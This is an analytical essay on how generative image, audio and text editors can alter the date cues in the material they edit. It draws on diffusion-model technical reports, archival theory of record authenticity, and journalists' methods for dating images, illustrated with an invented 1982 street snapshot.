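# Should generative models track and protect the temporal context of the material they edit?

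## What dates a photograph or document, and what an editing model does to it

People use generative models to edit photographs, recordings and documents, for example to sharpen old prints, colour black-and-white film, remove strangers from holiday pictures and rewrite letters. Many of these items are evidence of when something happened, and an edit can alter that evidence whether or not the user intends it. The question is whether a model should account for this, and if so, whether it should work out the date, keep the signs of it intact, or decline to change them.

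An item's temporal context is everything in or attached to it that shows when it was made and where it belongs in a sequence of events. Each piece of that context is a date cue. Stated cues give the date outright. Implied cues indicate a date only to someone who knows a relevant fact about the world, such as when a car model went on sale. Relational cues come from the item's place among other items.

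| Item | Stated | Implied | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Date stamp; capture time in the file's metadata | Cars, shop prices, the length of a shadow | Place in an album or on a strip of negatives |
| Letter or e-mail | Date line, postmark | Mention of a strike; an old typeface | Position in a thread; a reply that quotes it |
| Audio recording | An announcer reading out the date | Tape hiss; a song playing in the background | Order of takes on a reel |
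| Video | Clock overlay | Clothes, weather, film grain | The shots before and after it in the raw footage |

The example used throughout is invented. Someone scans a colour snapshot of a shopping street, stamped 14 SEP 82 in the lower right corner. Two cars are parked at the kerb, a cinema is advertising a film, and the shadows are long. The back of the print has the number 17 in pencil, and prints 16 and 18 show the same family on the same outing. The scanned file also has a creation date in 2026, which is the date of the scan rather than the photograph.

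Of these cues, only the stamp gives a day. The cars show that the picture is no older than their model year, and the shadows narrow down the hour but not the year. The stamp could be wrong, since plenty of people never set their camera's clock, and then the poster and the neighbouring prints would expose the error. So it matters if an edit blurs the poster, even if it leaves the stamp untouched.

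How well an implied cue works depends on the viewer. *The Anachronism Machine* (Baron, 2025) discusses a collage of Abraham Lincoln holding a portable stereo. Anyone who knows when such machines existed will see the joke, but Baron argues that a younger viewer may notice nothing wrong, because nothing inside the picture marks it as a composite. Baron argues more broadly that image models recombine the traces of the past "without regard for provenance", and so introduce anachronisms into the historical record. Baron, a film scholar, bases this argument on a handful of examples, and it concerns pictures that a model makes from a written prompt. An editing model starts from a source, so whether it introduces anachronisms depends largely on how it uses that source.

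### How a model edits a picture

In generative editing, a model produces a new version of all or part of an item from the original and an instruction. *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the task for pictures in much the same way, as producing an edited image from a source image and a text instruction. The definition does not require the output to reuse any of the original pixels.

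*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, from Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes one such system in enough detail to trace what happens to the snapshot. A language model can first rewrite the user's prompt. For edits, the team wants the rewrite to stay faithful to the instruction, but it also trained the rewriter partly on how attractive the resulting pictures were. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, then turns the input into numbers that represent its meaning. Separately, an autoencoder compresses the source picture, replacing each block of 16 by 16 pixels, which holds 768 colour values, with 64 numbers. Another network generates a new compressed picture, and a decoder turns that into pixels.

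The generating step is a diffusion process. Developers train such a network by mixing random noise into compressed pictures and having the network predict the noise. Zang and colleagues give the mixing rule as

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $z_0$ is the compressed picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ rises, until little but noise remains. To produce a picture the model works backwards from noise, removing some of it at each step (forty steps in the full Qwen-Image-2.0, four in a faster version). When it edits, the compressed source and the instruction are extra inputs at every step. They steer the outcome strongly. Still, every part of the new picture begins as noise, including the parts that nobody asked to change.

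The stamp can be damaged at two points along this route. One is the compression, before any editing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* that an autoencoder may return the word "orange" as "orango", an error that barely affects the usual pixel-by-pixel quality scores. They therefore ran text-recognition software on about 3,000 document images before and after compression and compared the readings, with 1 meaning identical text. A version of their autoencoder with the same compression settings as Qwen-Image-2.0 scored 0.92, and an older autoencoder with the same 16-fold reduction scored 0.15. The test used dense text with English letters only about ten pixels across, so a large, bright stamp should fare better, though a single wrong character could still change its date, for example from 82 to 83.

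When the scan is too blurred to show what the cinema poster says, a model told to sharpen it has to fill the gap with patterns from its training pictures, which may not suit 1982. *TempViz* (2026), a test of five text-to-image models, found that even the best of them often missed the period details a prompt called for. With historical maps, the models followed the date as little as 15% of the time. An editing model has the original image as well as a prompt, but the image probably doesn't help in the illegible patches, where guidance is most needed.

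Clear areas can change too. *RegionE* (2025) says existing editors apply one uniform generation process to the whole image, even when the instruction concerns a small region. *SR-Edit* (2026) attributes unintended changes elsewhere in the frame to the noisy starting point of that process. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of unrequested changes, including a person the model beautified and an elephant it moved. Most side effects are probably much fainter. *SR-Edit* analyzed one editing model and found only weak, unstructured changes outside the edited area. Such changes hardly matter in a face or a patch of sky, but they might in small lettering.

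Developers try to prevent this. During training, the Qwen Team rewards its model for keeping the layout and content of unmodified regions consistent with the source. This makes faithful copying more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the reward competes with another for carrying out the instruction. A user can also mark the area to change with a mask, but OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that the company's models use the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. When a region must stay identical pixel for pixel, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises pasting the approved edit into the original.

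Older tools work differently. A brightness filter applies the same formula to every pixel, so pixels that start with equal values end with equal values. A crop removes the edges of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged. Either can destroy a date cue, and cropping is the easiest way to remove a date stamp from a corner, but neither can add a new digit or a plausible poster.

Generative editing can also change a photograph in ways that aren't visible. In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the faint traces that a camera's sensor and processing leave in a picture from the scene it shows. In their scheme, simple transformations preserve both, generative retouching destroys the traces but preserves the scene, and a local generative edit changes the content in one place but disturbs the traces across the whole frame. They offer these as reference cases and concede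 that ordinary processing can also weaken the traces.

The unedited file is not always a reliable baseline either. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath et al., 2026) notes that cameras now run learned models when taking a picture, and that digital zoom and low-light enhancement can invent content that changes what the picture seems to show. Someone who digitises the 1982 print by photographing it with a phone may have altered the poster before opening any editing tool.

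### Sound, film and text

Restoring old footage works on the same principle. In *OmniVR*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a model to repair picture and sound together by artificially damaging 100,000 clean clips from internet recordings and having the model reverse the damage, which includes flicker, scratches, dust, hiss, clipping and loss of colour. The added difficulty is that scratches, hiss and the absence of colour are also implied date cues, so a model that succeeds at this task has learned to remove them. Lu and colleagues add noise to the damaged input "to discourage direct copying", since a straight copy would keep the defects. They warn, however, that an unconstrained generative model can improve realism while changing the identity or the event on screen.

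A language model that rewrites a letter has no pixels to compress, but it too produces a new version from start to finish. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zang and colleagues give the rule for image models of this type, and it holds for text as well:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its elements, each conditional on those before it. In a rewrite, the original letter and the instruction come first and the new letter follows. "14 September 1982" survives if copying it is the most probable continuation at each point, as it usually is for a plain date line. Implied and relational cues are more likely to be lost, because an instruction to modernise or tidy the prose makes changes to them more probable. "The wireless" becomes "the radio", "last Tuesday" becomes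 "recently", and the line that shows which message an e-mail was answering is removed as clutter. Deleting a paragraph by hand is the textual counterpart of a crop, because it leaves every other word as it was.

### What a model could do about the date

A model, or the product around it, could treat date cues in four ways. The first is to infer the date by reading the stamp and checking it against the cars and the poster. Inferring the date doesn't by itself change the picture, but it would let the model match a reconstructed shop sign to the period or flag a requested change that contradicts the rest of the scene.

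An editing model could preserve the cues that date a photograph. Preserving a date stamp doesn't require knowing the date, because software can paste the original corner back over the edited picture. Implied cues are harder to preserve because that requires identifying which details are cues, and those details are scattered across the frame and may be what the user wants sharpened.

Refusal would mean declining an instruction that would alter a cue, perhaps while carrying out the rest of the request. Its typical failure is a false alarm, in which a harmless request triggers a warning or refusal. Disclosure is milder, because the model makes the change and reports it in its reply, a visible label, or a signed provenance record attached to the file. A product could combine these approaches, for example by preserving cues unless the user asks for a change and disclosing any change it makes.

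If the owner of the snapshot uploads it and types "clean up this photo", it is unclear whether the request covers the date stamp. An editing model might remove it, because a date in the corner looks much like a watermark, and Zang and colleagues count watermark removal as image repair, alongside removing blur and noise. They also list shadow removal as a routine operation, though shadows show the hour at which a photo was taken. A vague request leaves a model free to make other changes too. In *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, Sun, Yin and Dong (2026) found that prompts to restore a picture led more often to invented objects and unwanted colour when they did not also ask for fidelity.

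In one variant, the user explicitly asks the model to remove the stamp, perhaps to frame the picture. The edit adds nothing false, but it removes the only cue to the day the picture was taken. In another, the user asks the model to change the year to 1992, which makes the date false. The cars would not expose the error, since ten-year-old cars were still on the road in 1992, but the film poster might. Implied cues like these are better at exposing a date that is too early than one that is too late.

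In the last variant, the user asks for the same change to 1992 and says the print is a prop for a film. The edited file could match the previous one pixel for pixel. Li and colleagues hold that whether an edit is acceptable depends on the context, the policy in force and the claim someone makes with the picture, and only these differ here. The model's only information about them is what the user types, and a person who wants a false alibi can also type "film prop". Any difference in how the two requests are treated therefore depends on the user's word or on what happens to the file afterwards.

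As of December 2026, no published study appears to give editing models dated material, request both neutral and date-changing edits, and record whether the models infer the date, preserve it, refuse the edit or disclose the change. The closest studies cover parts of this. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models detect modern objects added to photographs from 1870 to 1929. An ordinary editing model inserted those objects on instruction, so at least one editor did not refuse. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tests whether models detect forged details in famous images. Research on "temporal" editing often addresses a different problem. *What Time Tells Us?* (2025) deliberately shifts a scene to another time of day, and *ChronoEdit* (2025) treats the source and edited pictures as the first and last frames of a short video to keep objects consistent between them. An edit could be temporally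 consistent in this sense and still change the date from 1982 to 1992.

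## Archival theory: what makes a document authentic

Archivists have long had to copy, repair and move documents while keeping them usable as evidence, so they have worked out which changes matter. Much of their theory comes from diplomatics, the study of how documents are created, what form they take and how they reach later readers. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989) traces the discipline to seventeenth-century quarrels over forged charters. In 1675 Daniel Van Papenbroeck published rules for telling genuine parchments from false ones, then wrongly used them to condemn a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I. The Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon replied six years later with a treatise based on his examination of the ink, script, wording and seals of about two hundred documents.

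In the nineteenth century, Julius Ficker noticed that some documents had dates that did not fit their place of issue. He concluded that a legal act and the writing of the document about it could happen at different times. A date that looks wrong may therefore refer to another event in the document's history, much as the 2026 date on the scanned snapshot refers to when it was scanned.

In 1999 InterPARES, an international research project directed by Duranti, began to apply these methods to electronic records. In *Providing Grounds for Trust II*, MacNeil reports what the project's Authenticity Task Force concluded after three years of theory and case studies of working computer systems.

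### An authentic record can carry a false date

InterPARES's *Intellectual Framework* (2008) defines a record as a document that someone made or received in the course of a practical activity and set aside for action or reference. A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption. It is reliable if it can stand for the fact it is about, which depends on how complete its form is and how closely its creation was controlled. It is accurate to the degree that it is correct, precise and free of error.

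Whether a document is genuine is a separate question from whether its contents are true. Duranti gives the example of a birth certificate that has the wrong date of birth by accident but is still genuine, because the proper office issued it in the proper form. Medieval owners who lost their deeds to fire or war sometimes forged replacements, counterfeiting the signature and seal but keeping the original, true contents.

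A model that rebuilds an illegible cinema poster is in much the same position as those owners. Even if it names the right film, the new lettering is not evidence of what was showing that day, because it comes from the model's training rather than from the original poster.

Suppose the family took the snapshot in 1983, but the camera's clock was a year slow and stamped it 1982. If the owner asks a model to correct the stamp, the edit makes the picture more accurate but less authentic, because the camera never printed that date. A historian who later wondered why the family's stamps disagreed with their diary would have lost the clue that explains it. An archivist can avoid this trade-off by leaving the stamp alone and writing the right date in the catalogue.

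A stamp can be intact and still be unreliable. Duranti argues in *Reliability and Authenticity* that adding an electronic seal or time stamp does not make a message reliable if it was written without set form or controls. A certified copy is only as reliable as the document was when its author finished it. Similarly, if nobody checked the clock on a family camera, its stamp is weak evidence of the date, even if a model preserves the stamp perfectly.

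Duranti goes further and writes that "authentic, unreliable records are of no use to present and future users". That seems too strong for the snapshot, since the poster and the neighbouring prints, if unaltered, can still show that the stamp is wrong.

A model might infer a document's date, which checks accuracy, or preserve its date cues, which protects authenticity. InterPARES Trust's *accuracy* entry includes an archival definition under which the truthfulness of content can be established only by analyzing it.

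### The dates and links that identify a record

To show that a record is authentic, an archivist must establish its identity and demonstrate its integrity. A record's identity consists of the attributes that distinguish it from all other records: the people who took part in making it, the action or matter it concerns, its attachments, its links to other records, and its dates. MacNeil lists four kinds of date, illustrated here with an invented letter from a tenant to a landlord.

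| Date | What it marks | The tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological date | The date the author, or a system acting for the author, puts in the record while composing it | Typed at the top: 14 September |
| Transmission date | When the record leaves the place where its author produced it | Postmark: 16 September |
| Received date | When it reaches the addressee | The landlord's "received" stamp: 20 September |
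| Archival date | When the recipient officially adds it to the files | Entry in the landlord's register: 3 October |

If the tenant had to give notice by the 18th, the case may depend on the postmark and the "received" stamp rather than the typed date. A model that tidies a scan of the letter could easily erase the stamp as clutter. For the snapshot, the date in the corner serves as the chronological date, and the day someone numbered the prints and put them away roughly corresponds to the archival date. Archivists treat the 2026 file date as the date of reproduction and record it separately from the four dates.

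Dates matter so much in diplomatics that, according to Duranti, two originals sent to the same person are different documents even if they differ only in date. On that view, changing the year on the snapshot both introduces an error and presents it as a different picture.

The archival bond is the link between a record and the others that belong to the same activity, including those just before and after it. MacNeil writes that every record has this bond, that it forms when someone makes or receives the record and sets it aside, and that the record's purpose determines the bond's character. In an office, a classification code or file number usually expresses the bond. The pencilled 17 on the back of the snapshot does the same. If prints 16 and 18 are both stamped 14 SEP 82, the number is good evidence of when print 17 was taken, even if its own stamp is gone.

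No single file contains the archival bond, so a model that receives only the front of print 17 has no information about prints 16 and 18. At most, it can preserve whatever expresses the link, such as a file name or the line in an e-mail that shows which message it answers. The task force found that people neglected this part of identity long before generative editing. Many of the systems it studied did not capture the bond at all, and the organisations running them worried more about protecting integrity than about establishing identity. MacNeil concluded that such links need to be explicit before records leave the system in which people created and used them. Uploading one picture from an album to an editing service is a small example of a record leaving that system.

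Evidence of integrity mostly concerns how the record was handled. It includes which office dealt with the matter, which office keeps the official version, what kinds of notes people added afterwards and what technical modifications the record has undergone. A generative edit would count as a technical modification.

### What an archive must show before it vouches for a record

The task force turned these ideas into two sets of requirements. One set, the benchmark requirements, applies while records are still with the organisation that created them. The more of these the organisation meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. MacNeil describes the standard as circumstantial probability, not certainty. If the presumption is weak, an archivist can examine the records, for instance by comparing them with copies kept elsewhere, registers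 of incoming and outgoing mail, or backup tapes.

The baseline requirements apply once an archive has taken custody and starts to make copies. The archive must meet all of them before it can attest that its copies are authentic.

Several of the benchmark requirements bear on dates:

- The creator states the four dates and the archival bond explicitly and links them inextricably to the record, along with an indication of any technical modifications.
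- The creator controls who may modify, annotate or destroy a record, and monitors this with a log of what each person did to it.
- If several copies exist, the creator's procedures identify the authoritative one.

So do these baseline requirements:

- The archive keeps unbroken custody, and reproduction leaves the content and any required annotations and elements of form unchanged.
- The archive documents the date of each reproduction, the person responsible, the copy's relationship to the record it received, and the effect on form, content and use.
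- Where a copy fails to reproduce the elements that express identity and integrity, the archive says so in documentation that users can readily reach.
- The catalogue description reports the changes the records have undergone since their creation.

The two sets together support what InterPARES calls the chain of preservation. Archivists used to rely on a chain of custody, presuming a paper document authentic if it had never left responsible hands. Custody alone is not enough for digital records, because software has to rebuild the readable document from stored bits every time someone opens it, and each rebuilding can go wrong. The chain of preservation therefore covers the whole process of storing, retrieving and presenting a record. The snapshot's owner might keep the scan on one laptop for years and still break this chain by using an "enhance" button.

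### How much of a file may change

MacNeil holds that a record can have integrity without being precisely the same as when its author created it. Hardly any digital record would keep its integrity for long if its file had to stay identical. The task force counts an electronic record as essentially complete and uncorrupted if the message it must communicate to achieve its purpose is unaltered. The bits may change, provided that the articulation of the content stays the same, along with any annotations and elements of form that the creator requires.

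MacNeil illustrates this with an e-mail and a map. An authentic copy of an e-mail may consist of the text alone if it clearly gives the author, the recipients and the date. The copy needn't look as the original did on screen. A copy of a map has to keep the original's colours and the way it presents its features, but the archive may store it in any of several file formats.

Under this test, an editing tool may convert a scan to another format or reset a letter in a new typeface, unless the creator required the old one. It has much less freedom to change the wording. Replacing "the wireless" with "the radio" keeps the meaning but changes the articulation of the content, so a modernised letter would fail the test even if its date line and sense were unchanged. This standard is demanding for a language model but reasonable, since the older word was also a clue to the letter's date.

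Photographs are harder because it is often unclear what message they were meant to communicate. If the purpose of the snapshot was to remember a family outing, the poster is in the frame by accident, and a model could alter it without harming the record's integrity, even though the poster is one of the few ways to check the date stamp. Most implied cues, including the parked cars, are also accidental, so a test based on purpose protects them badly, though it protects a date stamp fairly well.

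MacNeil allows for records whose authority depends on preserving them in their original state, and a police photograph of the same street after a collision would probably be one. It is meant to show where everything was, so the shadows and cars are part of its message. A photograph's purpose can also change, as when a family picture becomes evidence forty years later in a dispute over when a shop opened. An editing model seldom has information about a picture's current purpose and has none about its future ones. The cautious course is to treat a photograph like MacNeil's map and allow changes to the file format but not to what the picture shows. Changes to colour and sharpness need some care too, because the task force's list of possible elements of form includes deliberately chosen colours, the resolution of image files and the sample rate of sound files. Colouring a black-and-white print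 or enlarging a small scan therefore isn't automatically neutral.

This theory is hard to apply to private material. Under the requirements, the creator decides which elements of form matter, usually by laying down a procedure, and families have no such procedures. Duranti warned in 1989 that a study of forms "may reveal little about the real nature of" an amateur photograph, because people follow few rules in private life. The theory works best for the records of a court, a hospital or a ministry, while someone still has to decide what matters in a family snapshot.

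The InterPARES concept of bounded variability also helps to distinguish generative editing from older tools. Some digital records, such as a report generated from a database, look different depending on how someone opens them. InterPARES still accepts them as records if fixed rules control the changes, the same query always gives the same result, and all the views draw on stable content. A brightness slider works this way, but a diffusion model that starts from fresh random noise can produce a different poster each time it is given the same instruction. Using the same noise each time could make the result repeatable, but an invented poster would still not be a view of anything in the original.

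### Is the edited snapshot a damaged record, a copy or a new record?

The paper print is still in its drawer, unchanged. In Duranti's scheme, the negative is an unfinished stage, the first print is the original, and prints made and distributed later are "copies in the form of original". The scan is closest to an imitative copy, which reproduces the original's content and form but can still be told apart from it.

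When a user asks a model to "clean up this photo", the output remains an imitative copy if everything visible has survived. If the model has guessed at the poster, the output is a faulty copy, which an archive could keep only with a note of what it fails to reproduce. Duranti accepts that an imitative copy may be partial, which lends some support to removing the date stamp from a photo meant for a picture frame. The version without the stamp is a partial copy that lacks an element of its identity, and recording the missing date in a note would repair most of the harm.

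Changing the snapshot's year to 1992, however, makes it a forgery if its owner passes it off as real. Duranti uses the term pseudo-original for a copy whose maker imitates the original to deceive. The altered snapshot is arguably worse, because no photograph from 1992 existed for it to copy.

The film prop may have the same pixels as the forgery, but archival theory treats it differently. The prop is a new record, made in the course of producing a film, and its chronological date is 2026. The "1992" in the corner is part of its content, like a date in a novel. Its archival bond with the script, the prop list and the invoice distinguishes it from the forgery. That bond is better evidence than the user's word, but only for someone who can see the production's files, so it doesn't help when the prop circulates without them.

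An edit damages a record outright only when the output replaces it, as when someone saves an edited phone picture over the only copy or rewrites an e-mail in place. InterPARES's *Glossary* (2025) defines corruption as a change after which a record "can no longer be considered the one that it purports to be". Saving the result as a separate file therefore probably protects the record better than even the model's most careful rendering of the lettering.

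A model could not certify its own output either. In archival practice, a copy is authentic if the official preserver attests that it conforms to the record. The preserver must be a trusted custodian with no reason to alter the records or let others alter them. An editing service does not fit that role because its purpose is to alter material. It can, however, supply the documentation an archive would need: when the edit took place, who asked for it, which source it used and what it changed. Even a proper attestation does not show that the record is true, since, as Duranti points out, a certified copy of a false document is still an authentic copy.

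Archivists have done little work on AI-generated images. *AI-Generated Images as an Emergent Record Format* (Bushey, 2023) reviewed the literature on these images and found that archival and recordkeeping knowledge was absent from it. The review grouped existing concerns under six headings, including authenticity and verifiability, manipulation and misinformation, and transparency. Bushey planned to analyze such images next, using the methods of diplomatics. Calling them a record format implies that an image like the prop can be synthetic and still be an authentic record of the activity that produced it.

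### Authenticity as a matter of use

Some archivists doubt that authenticity is an inherent property of a document. They think that ideas of what makes a record trustworthy have changed over time and serve particular institutions, and that users decide what counts as authentic when they interpret and use a record. If a family has hung the retouched street scene on the wall for thirty years, and everyone treats it as the picture of that day, it is hard to say in what sense it is inauthentic.

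According to Duranti, people in the ancient world commonly believed that a document became authentic by being kept in the right place, such as a temple or a public archive, whatever its form. InterPARES presumes that records are authentic when their creator relies on them in the ordinary course of business. CoreTrustSeal, which certifies data repositories, defines authenticity as the degree to which a person or system regards an object as what it purports to be, so the same file can be more authentic to one viewer than to another.

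The most damaging evidence comes from the task force's own case studies. The task force had hoped to sort electronic records into types and specify which elements each type needed to be authentic, but MacNeil reports that the attempt failed. The importance of an element depended so heavily on the organisation and the procedure that no general pattern emerged, and a surprising number of the systems did not appear to contain records at all by the criteria of diplomatics. MacNeil compares the situation to the age of medieval manuscripts, when documents normally varied, and calls the effort a warning against generalising too early. MacNeil (2004) later pointed to the value of using several methods and interpretive frameworks in archival research.

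The archivists tried to list the elements that make a document authentic and could not, so developers have no universal list of details to train an editing model to protect.

MacNeil replies that the standard elements are incomplete but still relevant, and that they give archivists a framework for accommodating variation. Duranti also describes how people exploited the ancient rule about places by bringing forgeries to the records offices so that they would become authentic there. Judgements that vary with the viewer still need a basis, and CoreTrustSeal's definition of authenticity names evidence as that basis. The family is free to treat the retouched picture as the true one, but a grandchild who wants to dispute that needs the stamp, the poster, or at least a note that someone changed them. Someone who holds the interpretive view therefore has as much reason as Duranti to object when an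 edit removes a date cue without recording the change.

Given this failure, MacNeil suggests that archivists might worry less about whether a record is complete and unchangeable, and more about whether the system can track changes to it. They would have to decide which changes to record and defend the choice, since recording every change is neither feasible nor desirable. This shifts some of the emphasis from preserving date cues to disclosing what happened to them.

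### Recording what the tool did

The project's current phase, InterPARES Trust AI, covers the tracking of changes under the name "paradata". Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, gives the team's working definition of paradata as information about the procedures and tools that people use to create and process information, how those tools operated, and who used them. Metadata is the information a user needs to find, display and analyse the record. For the snapshot, metadata includes the fact that it shows a shopping street on 14 September 1982, while paradata includes the fact that its owner ran a named version of an editing model on it in December 2026 with the prompt "clean up this photo".

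The team divides paradata into technical and organisational kinds. Technical paradata includes the model and its version, training data, measured performance and logs. Organisational paradata includes policies, staff training and impact assessments. Duranti contrasts paradata with explainable AI, which concerns why a tool produced a given output from a given input. An archive has to account for more, including who chose the tool and what effect it had. Feliciati and Duranti (2025) add in *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives* that archives need to collect paradata for as long as they use a system, not only when they adopt it.

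Duranti also wants archives to keep evidence of intermediate steps and of how they relate to the final decision. Suppose the owner of a photo typed "clean up this photo" and a prompt rewriter like the one in Qwen-Image-2.0 turned that into an instruction to remove all text from the corners. Someone reading a log with only the owner's words would misplace the blame for the missing stamp. Duranti notes that under existing frameworks an AI system is not an author responsible for its own actions. The author of an edited picture therefore has to be a person or an organisation, which makes it important to record fairly what they asked for.

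The project designed paradata for archives, which have staff to maintain it and reasons to be honest. A family with a phone isn't used to keeping such records and would depend on the editing product to write the log, perhaps as Content Credentials. The log would also have to describe what the edit changed. An entry like "Edited with a generative model, 5 December 2026" gives a historian reason to suspect the whole picture. "Date stamp removed; poster lettering reconstructed" identifies which cues to distrust, but to write it the product would have to detect what its own model had changed. Neither entry restores the original poster, which survives only if someone kept the unedited scan or the print.

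## Professional practice: how journalists establish when an image was made

Journalists often start with an anonymous copy from social media and a caption that may be false, whereas archivists usually receive a photograph with some account of where it has been. Journalists have therefore learned to date photographs and videos using evidence such as their content and other copies in circulation, a practice they call chronolocation.

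### The five checks

Many journalists learned verification from *Verifying Online Information*, a guide last updated in 2019 by First Draft, an organisation that trained reporters. The guide divides verification into five checks, shown here with the kinds of edit that would damage the evidence for each.

| Check | Question | Edits that would damage the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Is this the original, or a copy of something older? | Cropping, mirroring or redrawing the picture until a search no longer matches it to earlier copies |
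| Source | Who took it, as opposed to who posted it? | Removing a photographer's credit, a watermark or a username |
| Date | When did they take it? | Removing a date stamp; changing a poster, a number plate or a shadow |
| Location | Where did they take it? | Replacing the background; redrawing shop signs or a distinctive roof |
| Motivation | Why did they take it? | Cutting off a caption that marks the picture as satire or as an artwork |

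First Draft tells reporters to check provenance first. If the picture is a copy, the name, date and place attached to it may all belong to the person who reposted it. The photographer's motivation is the hardest thing to establish, and First Draft concedes that even asking the photographer may not produce the truth. A model faces the same difficulty when a user says an altered snapshot is a film prop.

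Fact-checkers do seem to work this way. In *Image, Tell me your story!*, Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024) collected 1,676 images from articles by fact-checking organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan, and used a language model to extract the answers to the five questions. Each question was answered in at least 68% of the articles, and 87% of the images had answers to three or more. One picture supposedly showed an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021, but the fact-checkers established that it showed a US plane in the Philippines in 2013, which is more useful to readers than a verdict of "false" alone.

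### Old pictures presented as new

The Kabul picture is typical of a very common deception, in which someone presents a real photograph or video as showing a later event. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, dealt with several cases in the autumn of 2026. *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a clip said to show an incident at the RAF Lakenheath air base on 13 November had been online since at least 31 May. In *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel*, Bayley (2026) debunked a clip that the charity had already written about twice. Sometimes the date is almost the only thing wrong, as with the two-year-old clip in Full Fact's *Viral NATO video isn’t a ‘new ad campaign’* (2026).

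The method is popular because it takes no skill. It also works well. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) argues that an authentic photograph makes whatever claim accompanies it more believable. Because nobody has altered the picture, there is no manipulation for forensic software to detect.

The largest survey of fact-checks supports this, though it is now three years old. In *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), trained raters classified claims from 135,838 English-language fact-checks, most of them published between 2016 and November 2023. Among misleading images, false context was the most common technique in every period with enough data, ahead of altering the picture and writing a false claim on it.

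More recent figures come from Community Notes, the system through which users of X attach corrections to posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used software to sort about 150,000 posts that had received such notes between January 2021 and January 2026. Of the images, 60.2% were authentic pictures with misleading captions, 23.3% were edited and 16.3% were AI-generated. For videos, the shares were 75.6%, 9.3% and 12.8%. The software agreed with human labels about nine times in ten.

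These figures cover every kind of false context, including captions that give the wrong place, people or event as well as the wrong date. Nobody has a good figure for dates alone. *AMMeBa* had a subtype for false dates, but about 40% of its false-context images fitted none of its subtypes. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2026) reanalysed a sample of the same images with a vision-language model and found that false events and false identities were more common than false dates. However, the model had instructions to choose "place" whenever both place and date were wrong, so the count of false dates is too low. *MMMMM* also found that wrong dates, places and events were all especially common in posts about armed conflict, where a picture's date often matters most.

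Generated pictures are a growing share of what fact-checkers examine. The European Digital Media Observatory's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) reports that they featured in 15% of the 1,525 articles European fact-checkers published in September 2026. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content accounts for nearly a quarter of all the organisation's checks.

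Most people who pass off an old picture as new never edit it, so an editing model that protected every date cue would prevent little of this deception. It would help people who later try to expose a false date, because they need those cues.

### From the earliest copy to a range of dates

A reporter usually begins with a reverse image search, which finds web pages containing copies of a picture. The date of the earliest copy is the latest the picture could have been made. This was enough to disprove the Lakenheath claim, even though it didn't establish when someone had filmed the lights. The time stamp on a post also gives only a latest possible date, because it records the upload, which may have come years after the photograph.

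Tonglet and colleagues found that 86% of the articles they collected mentioned a reverse image search, while only about 2% mentioned techniques for working out the location from the image. The true share of reverse image searches is probably higher, because writers, as Dufour and colleagues suspect, tend to leave out failed searches. When Tonglet and colleagues ran images with known earlier copies through a single search service, it found usable pages for only 66% of them.

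An edit can make the search less likely to find a match. Screenshots already cause this problem by adding buttons and borders and lowering the picture's quality. A generative "enhancement" of old war footage could have a similar effect if it changed enough of the frame, and viewers would have no border to show them that the footage had been altered. The search would help little with the 1982 street scene in any case, because the first online copy dates from 2026 and the image could have been made at any time in the 44 years before that.

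Journalists next check the metadata. Digital cameras write the time, the settings and sometimes the coordinates into the image file, in a format called Exif. Almost all social media platforms remove this data on upload, so First Draft's guide advises reporters to ask the uploader to e-mail the original file. Free programs could already rewrite a capture time with a single command in 2019, so the guide's claim that only the most sophisticated fraudsters alter metadata was optimistic even then. An editing tool can also destroy this evidence by accident if it saves its output as a new file with the current date and none of the original metadata.

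If the date is still unknown, the reporter has to establish where the image was made. *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism*, a tutorial from the European Broadcasting Union, treats this as a precondition for every later step. That holds for weather, building work and the sun, which depend on where the camera was, but a car model or a film poster can narrow down the date without a location. To find the place, reporters compare roofs, hills, road layouts and shop names with maps and satellite pictures. Replacing the background makes this comparison impossible, and redrawing a sign may do more harm because it can lead the reporter to the wrong town.

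Once journalists know the place, each datable feature gives them either an earliest or a latest possible date for the image. Suppose that the street in the snapshot is in England and that someone has cropped off the date stamp.

- **Signs and number plates.** British number plates of the period ended in a letter for the year of registration. A plate ending in Y means that the photograph is no older than August 1982. A model that sharpened a blurred Y into a V would move that limit back three years. Blurring the plate for privacy, which many people do, would remove it.
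- **Construction.** If council records show that workers demolished the shop next to the cinema in May 1984, the picture is older than that. For recent images, reporters look through dated satellite pictures for the stage a building had reached. Scaffolding and cranes are useful for this, and they are also among the first things people ask an editor to remove from a holiday picture.
- **Weather.** A dry street rules out days of steady rain. Weather records can exclude many dates but seldom single one out, because so many days are alike. Replacing a grey sky with a blue one would exclude the wrong days.

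If $a_i$ are the earliest dates that the features allow and $b_j$ the latest, the photograph's date $t$ must satisfy

$$\max_i a_i \;\le\; t \;\le\; \min_j b_j$$

In this example, the image was made between August 1982 and May 1984. The film poster could narrow this to a few weeks if the film had only one run.

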